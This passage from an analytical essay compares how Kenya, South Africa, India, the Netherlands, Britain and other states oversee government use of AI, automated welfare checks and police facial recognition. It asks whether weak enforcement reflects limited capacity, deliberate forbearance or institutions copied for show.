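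Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026) reports that by 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy. The ICT ministry began work on that policy with outside experts in November 2025. Kenya already has a national AI strategy, a five-year plan from March 2025. It needs at least 152 billion shillings, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*. That is about 30 billion a year, or 35 times the ODPC's budget. The government may not raise all of it, but the law to control AI has no budget estimate or timetable, unlike the plan to spread it.

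### South Africa's withdrawn policy

The draft that the Government Gazette (2026) published on 10 April would require more of the state than any of the other three texts. Every public-sector AI system would need a human rights impact assessment, and every institution using AI would have to name an accountable official. People affected by an automated decision would get a plain-language notice and a way to challenge the decision. Independent examiners would periodically certify high-stakes systems, which would work much like an expiry date.

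A judge or journalist could check whether an official had been named or a notice was missing without special skills. The draft was weaker on who would do the rest of the checking. It proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulatory authority, an ombudsperson, a safety institute and an insurance fund for victims, but gave none of them a budget or staff numbers. It listed a licence for high-risk systems only as an option.

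The draft also included the option of using principles instead of detailed rules, to keep regulation agile, and favoured broad "guardrails" partly because the country is short of resources. By Kaplow's argument, that shortage is a reason to prefer detailed rules, because principles save work for the department that writes the policy but make more work for the Information Regulator in every case. Agility has some value for technology that changes quickly, but the welfare checks that harmed grant applicants compared old databases, and a precise rule on those checks would not go out of date quickly.

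The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy on 26 April for an unrelated reason, the invented sources in its reference list. He said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without checking them (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) put the share of fictitious academic references at 10 per cent or more. The withdrawal became official in the Gazette of 12 June (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026).

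A new draft of South Africa's AI policy should reach the cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In November the officials redrafting it told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief members on it, and the committee then discussed a dedicated AI Act (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). An Act could bind the police and SASSA, whereas a policy mainly sets out the government's intentions for departments.

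### India's guidelines

The AI governance guidelines that India's IT ministry published in November 2025 conclude that the country does not need a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing statutes and regulators and on voluntary commitments by companies, with a new inter-ministerial group for coordination and an AI Safety Institute for technical advice. One of their seven principles puts innovation ahead of restraint, other things being equal.

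For private companies this is a defensible choice. Laws on fraud, consumer protection and discrimination apply whatever tool a company uses, and regulators for banking and telecoms have experience and staff. It also spares India from writing detailed rules for technology that may soon change.

The same approach gives people much less protection against the state, because the existing laws have gaps where the state uses AI, especially in policing. The guidelines fill none of these gaps, so a police force can follow all their advice and still scan a protest, and ignoring the advice is not illegal.

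## Is the obstacle lack of capacity or lack of will?

India's government has published AI guidelines that no ministry is required to follow, and has created a data regulator but appointed no one to it. It may want to check its agencies but be too disorganised to do so, or it may prefer to leave them alone. Money and training would help in the first case but do little in the second.

### Unable, unwilling or for show

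Research on state capacity starts from the observation that passing a law is much easier than carrying it out. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) estimates that the 15 weakest states would take 672 years on average to match Singapore's administration at the pace they had kept since independence. On this view, a regulator fails to act against the police because it lacks inspectors and experience, and would act if it had them.

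The same paper warns that more spending may not improve results. A survey in the 1990s found teachers absent 48 per cent of the time in rural schools in several Indian states. In 2001 the government began a national programme that paid for more teachers, training and buildings. When the researchers returned in 2008, enrolment had risen, but the preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48 per cent.

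Pritchett and colleagues blame such failures partly on isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere and gains legitimacy from the form alone. In the Solomon Islands, foreign aid paid for a courthouse costing millions of dollars, which the courts used twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases grew. A related mistake is "premature load bearing", or giving a new organisation more work than it can yet do. Kenya's AI bill, with its EU-style risk levels and three new bodies, could lead to both problems.

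The political scientist Alisha Holland offers a different explanation, which she calls forbearance. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland 2015) defines it as intentional and revocable government leniency towards lawbreaking, so the state must be able to enforce the law and choose not to. According to her *Why all the illegal street vending*, mayors of Bogotá who depended on poor voters sharply cut police operations against illegal street vendors from 2003, while the police budget rose. Governments often know about the lawbreaking, too. In Princeton University's *Forbearance as Redistribution* (2017), she said that many officials watch new land occupations on Google Earth and politicians then decide what to do.

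In Holland's account, politicians tolerate offences by the poor to win votes. A government that tolerates breaches by its own police gains something else, such as arrests it can advertise. Her definition of forbearance still fits, but applying it requires evidence of intent, which is hard to find. She notes that governments can withhold resources to avoid enforcing the law, so an understaffed office could reflect either a lack of capacity or a lack of will.

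*Understanding Institutional Weakness*, by Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo, compares the costs of complying with a rule, breaking it and getting it changed. A rule is strong only if the expected penalty for breaking it and the cost of changing it are both greater than the cost of complying. Changing the rules costs India's central government very little, because it can exempt a police force from the whole data protection Act by notification. In South Africa, the police would need an Act of Parliament with adequate safeguards to get an exemption.

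The book also describes "insignificant" rules, which people obey because doing so requires no change in their behavior. An exempted Indian police force could comply fully with the Act while scanning every protest.

The explanations differ in what they predict when a regulator gets more money:

| Explanation | What more money would do | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| The government cannot enforce | Cases rise against companies and the police alike | Other public services that need the same skills also work badly |
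| The government chooses not to enforce | Cases rise against companies but not against favoured agencies | Cheap steps left undone, and breaches that officials know about |
| The government copies laws for show | More offices, campaigns and reports, with little change in what agencies do | Laws that resemble foreign ones, with nobody ready to apply them |

### Cheap steps left undone

Lack of capacity does not easily explain why India's Board is empty. The Board has the money to pay its members, and the same state runs Aadhaar. But the delay does not prove intent, because Indian governments also leave many tribunals short of members, including some with no power over the police, and a two-year term may attract few good candidates. The exemptions are better evidence of a choice, because legislators had to write them.

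South Africa's distress grant fits both explanations. The government's databases were outdated because it lacked capacity, but it also chose to bar new evidence in appeals, a rule it could have removed at little cost.

Kenya's record fits the capacity explanation better, since its regulator issued more decisions as its budget grew. The regulator's totals do not separate out public bodies, so nobody can check whether it was lenient with the police. But if the government skipped the impact assessment again for Maisha Namba, as the petitioners said, lack of capacity is a weak explanation for that.

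Brinks and colleagues point out that a state's ability to enforce a law today reflects what its governments invested years before, so a long-standing shortage of capacity casts doubt on whether they wanted enforcement. That doubt is weaker for a new regulator such as Kenya's, which opened only in 2020. Even a committed government would have needed several years to train its investigators.

### SyRI and the Dutch benefits scandal

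The Netherlands is evidence that lack of capacity is not the main obstacle, because it is a rich state with experienced officials and has still struggled to control its own systems.

A 2014 Dutch law let public bodies link records such as tax, benefits, housing and debt data in a fraud-detection system called SyRI (System Risk Indication). The authorities used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, where it flagged addresses for investigation. Civil-liberties groups, the country's largest trade union federation and two writers sued in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how it worked. The state did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

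That case went well for the claimants, although it took two years. Meanwhile, the tax office was doing much greater damage. Over more than a decade it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and told them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a self-learning model helped choose which claims officials examined, and it counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

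Every kind of oversight body was in place. The National Ombudsman reported on about 230 of the families in 2017 and recommended compensation, but the tax office did not pay it at the time. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the issue, and the government resigned over it on 15 January 2021. The data regulator fined the finance ministry 2.75 million euros in December 2021 and 3.7 million euros in April 2022, but the ministry manages the treasury that receives such fines.

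High capacity made the harm worse because the Dutch tax office was efficient at collecting money that people did not owe. It also helped the state compensate victims. The state promised them at least 30,000 euros each and soon expected to spend more than 5 billion euros in total, though it was still working through claims five years after the government fell. Parliament has since passed a law on data-sharing between authorities, in force from March 2025, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

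### What British police did after Bridges

Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over live facial recognition that he believed had scanned him while he was shopping in December 2017 and at a protest in March 2018. He lost in the High Court, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three points. It found that the rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watch-list and where to place the cameras, that the impact assessment was deficient, and that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

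The court did not require a new statute, so the police could fix the defects by rewriting their own documents. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police also had the National Physical Laboratory test the software, and the results were published in 2023. The laboratory found no significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at the higher threshold settings, but more false matches for Black people at lower ones. No police force in the four countries has published a test of this kind, so Bridges's lawsuit achieved something useful. South Wales Police then resumed regular use of the software.

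In September 2024 the Metropolitan Police adopted a facial recognition policy that limits the cameras to three situations, sets criteria for watch-lists and requires officers to consider whether a deployment would discourage lawful protest. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy. In February 2024 the police's system had matched Thompson to a photograph of his brother, and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*.

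Two features of the case limit what it settles. The claimants accepted the police had the power to use the technology and did not argue the policy was disproportionate. The judges also refused to admit expert reports on how far the cameras reach and how well they work, because the question was whether the rules constrained officers enough, a test that a force with good lawyers can pass. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the decision was set to be appealed.

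Police use of facial recognition has grown in the meantime. On 4 November, more than six years after Bridges, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a planned statute and mentioned £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. It credited fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in about six months. A new watchdog would be able to seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. A day later, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the ministry was considering live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events.

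Britain had at least seven bodies with some role in oversight, according to the Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework*, which calls the arrangement a "patchwork". In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked whether the new body would have enough resources, and noted that practice still differs between police forces. By 17 November the bill had not reached Parliament.

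A state with this many lawyers and officials could have legislated earlier, so the long delay seems to reflect low priority more than limited capacity.

### Europe's short-staffed regulators

European data regulators, like those in Kenya and Brazil, complain of being under-resourced. In a 2021 survey by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, about four in five said they did not have enough resources. Interviews by the EU's fundamental rights agency in 2024 found that the volume of individual complaints left many regulators little time for their own investigations. The Dutch regulator had about 180 staff around the time it investigated the tax office, and argued that it needed about 470.

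Some of these offices act against the state anyway. Sweden's regulator, with roughly 100 staff, fined a municipality 200,000 kronor in 2019 after a school used facial recognition to take attendance in a class of 22 pupils. In February 2021 it fined the national police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview AI, an American service that searches photographs taken from the web. Kenya's ODPC has about as many staff but serves a population five times larger. Swedish law applies data-protection duties to the police and lets the regulator fine them.

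Britain's ICO is far bigger, with about 1,000 staff. In 2018 it ordered the Metropolitan Police to correct serious breaches in a database of suspected gang members, so a well-funded regulator can act against the police. But it has not stopped the police from using live facial recognition, though in 2024 it ordered a private company, Serco Leisure, to stop using facial recognition to check employees' attendance. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports responsible police use of the technology with effective safeguards.

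Forbearance would explain that contrast, because Serco had no political backing and the police had a great deal. The regulator could reply that the cases differ on the merits, because Serco could have used key cards, while police have no equally easy way to find a wanted person in a crowd.

### Money, independence or political competition

Kenya and India are the most useful pair for judging the effect of money because their incomes per person are similar. Kenya gives its regulator about 15 shillings (12 US cents) per inhabitant a year, while India allocates its Board about 0.07 rupees, less than a tenth of a cent. A country at India's income level can therefore afford a working office, so the gap comes from a political decision, not poverty. Money seems to affect how many cases a regulator decides and how fast, and Brazil's growth in regulator staff will provide more evidence.

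The independence of enforcement bodies explains more than their capacity does. India's government chooses the members of its Data Protection Board and can leave their seats empty. In each of the other three countries, an official with some protection from ministers was in office and has acted against a public body. Courts and audit institutions, whose members are hardest to remove, issued most of the orders that stopped a system.

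But in those three countries, a regulator's independence does not predict how far it constrained the state. South Africa's regulator has the strongest formal protection, yet it lost its largest case against the state to reach judgment because it brought no evidence. The most far-reaching order came from Brazil's ANPD, which had spent two and a half years attached to the justice ministry.

A regulator's distance from the government body it confronts may matter as much as its formal status. The ANPD, a federal body, stopped a state government's system. South Africa's national regulator has so far obtained a court judgment only against a small municipality. Officials risk less by confronting another level of government than by confronting the one that funds their office. Exceptions include the ANPD's warnings to the federal Health Ministry and the Paraná audit court's order against its own state's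 camera tender.

Political competition has a limited direct effect on how states use AI. Telangana's voters replaced the governing party in December 2023, but the new government kept the software that checks ration cards, and its police launched another facial-recognition app in October 2026. Kenya's new president dropped one identity programme and began another. In South Africa, the African National Congress lost its majority in 2024, and the coalition that followed appealed against the ruling on the distress grant. In Brazil, left-wing governments in Bahia bought facial recognition early, and right-wing governments elsewhere bought it later.

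Political competition has a larger indirect effect, because opposition politicians bring cases. A city councillor challenged Smart Sampa, an Indian member of Parliament challenged the scanning at Jantar Mantar, and Brazilian parties challenged both the phone-data measure and the sale of Celepar. Competition can also protect the people who hear those cases. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has argued that politicians who expect to lose power accept strong courts as insurance, since they may soon need the courts' protection. But an opposition politician's complaint achieves little if the government controls the office that receives it.

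On this evidence, independence best explains why India's regulator has done nothing while the other three have acted, money affects how much work regulators do, and competition produces many of the challenges. Four cases cannot settle the matter. Even if each factor could only be high or low, there would be eight combinations, or 16 if we add whether the law covers the police, and four countries can show at most four of them. The countries also differ in legal tradition and in the age of their institutions, and knowing a regulator's record may influence how someone rates its independence.

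A comparison within one country would hold more of these factors constant. Brazil's 26 states and federal district each have an audit court, all working under the same national procurement law. A researcher could check whether courts with more staff, or with a smaller share of former politicians among their members, suspend purchases of surveillance technology more often. Kenya will offer a smaller test when a new data commissioner takes over the same office and law.

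### Whether strong checks would slow useful services

A common objection to strong checks in poor states is that a delay that would inconvenience people in a rich country can leave people in a poor one without food. South Africa's distress grant began within weeks of the 2020 lockdown because software, rather than thousands of clerks, checked the applications. At the grant's present size, a three-month wait for a regulator's approval would hold back about 9 billion rand (8 million people times 370 rand a month times three months). Kenya's government made a similar objection to the suspensions of Maisha Namba.

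The warning about premature load bearing strengthens the objection, because a government that dislikes oversight could cite an overloaded office's backlog as a reason to abolish the office.

The delay a check causes depends on what it holds up. The grant could have started at once if only the software's power to refuse people had needed approval, with the treasury bearing the cost of waiting. When police use cameras to search a crowd, nobody is waiting for a payment, so the objection to delay has to rest on crimes the cameras would have prevented. São Paulo's evidence that the cameras prevent crime is weak. Croydon's is a 10.5 per cent fall in crime from the previous year, which could have other causes.

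Poor states also have less money to repair mistakes. The Netherlands could pay billions of euros to the parents its tax office had wronged, while Telangana took years to restore a few ration cards.
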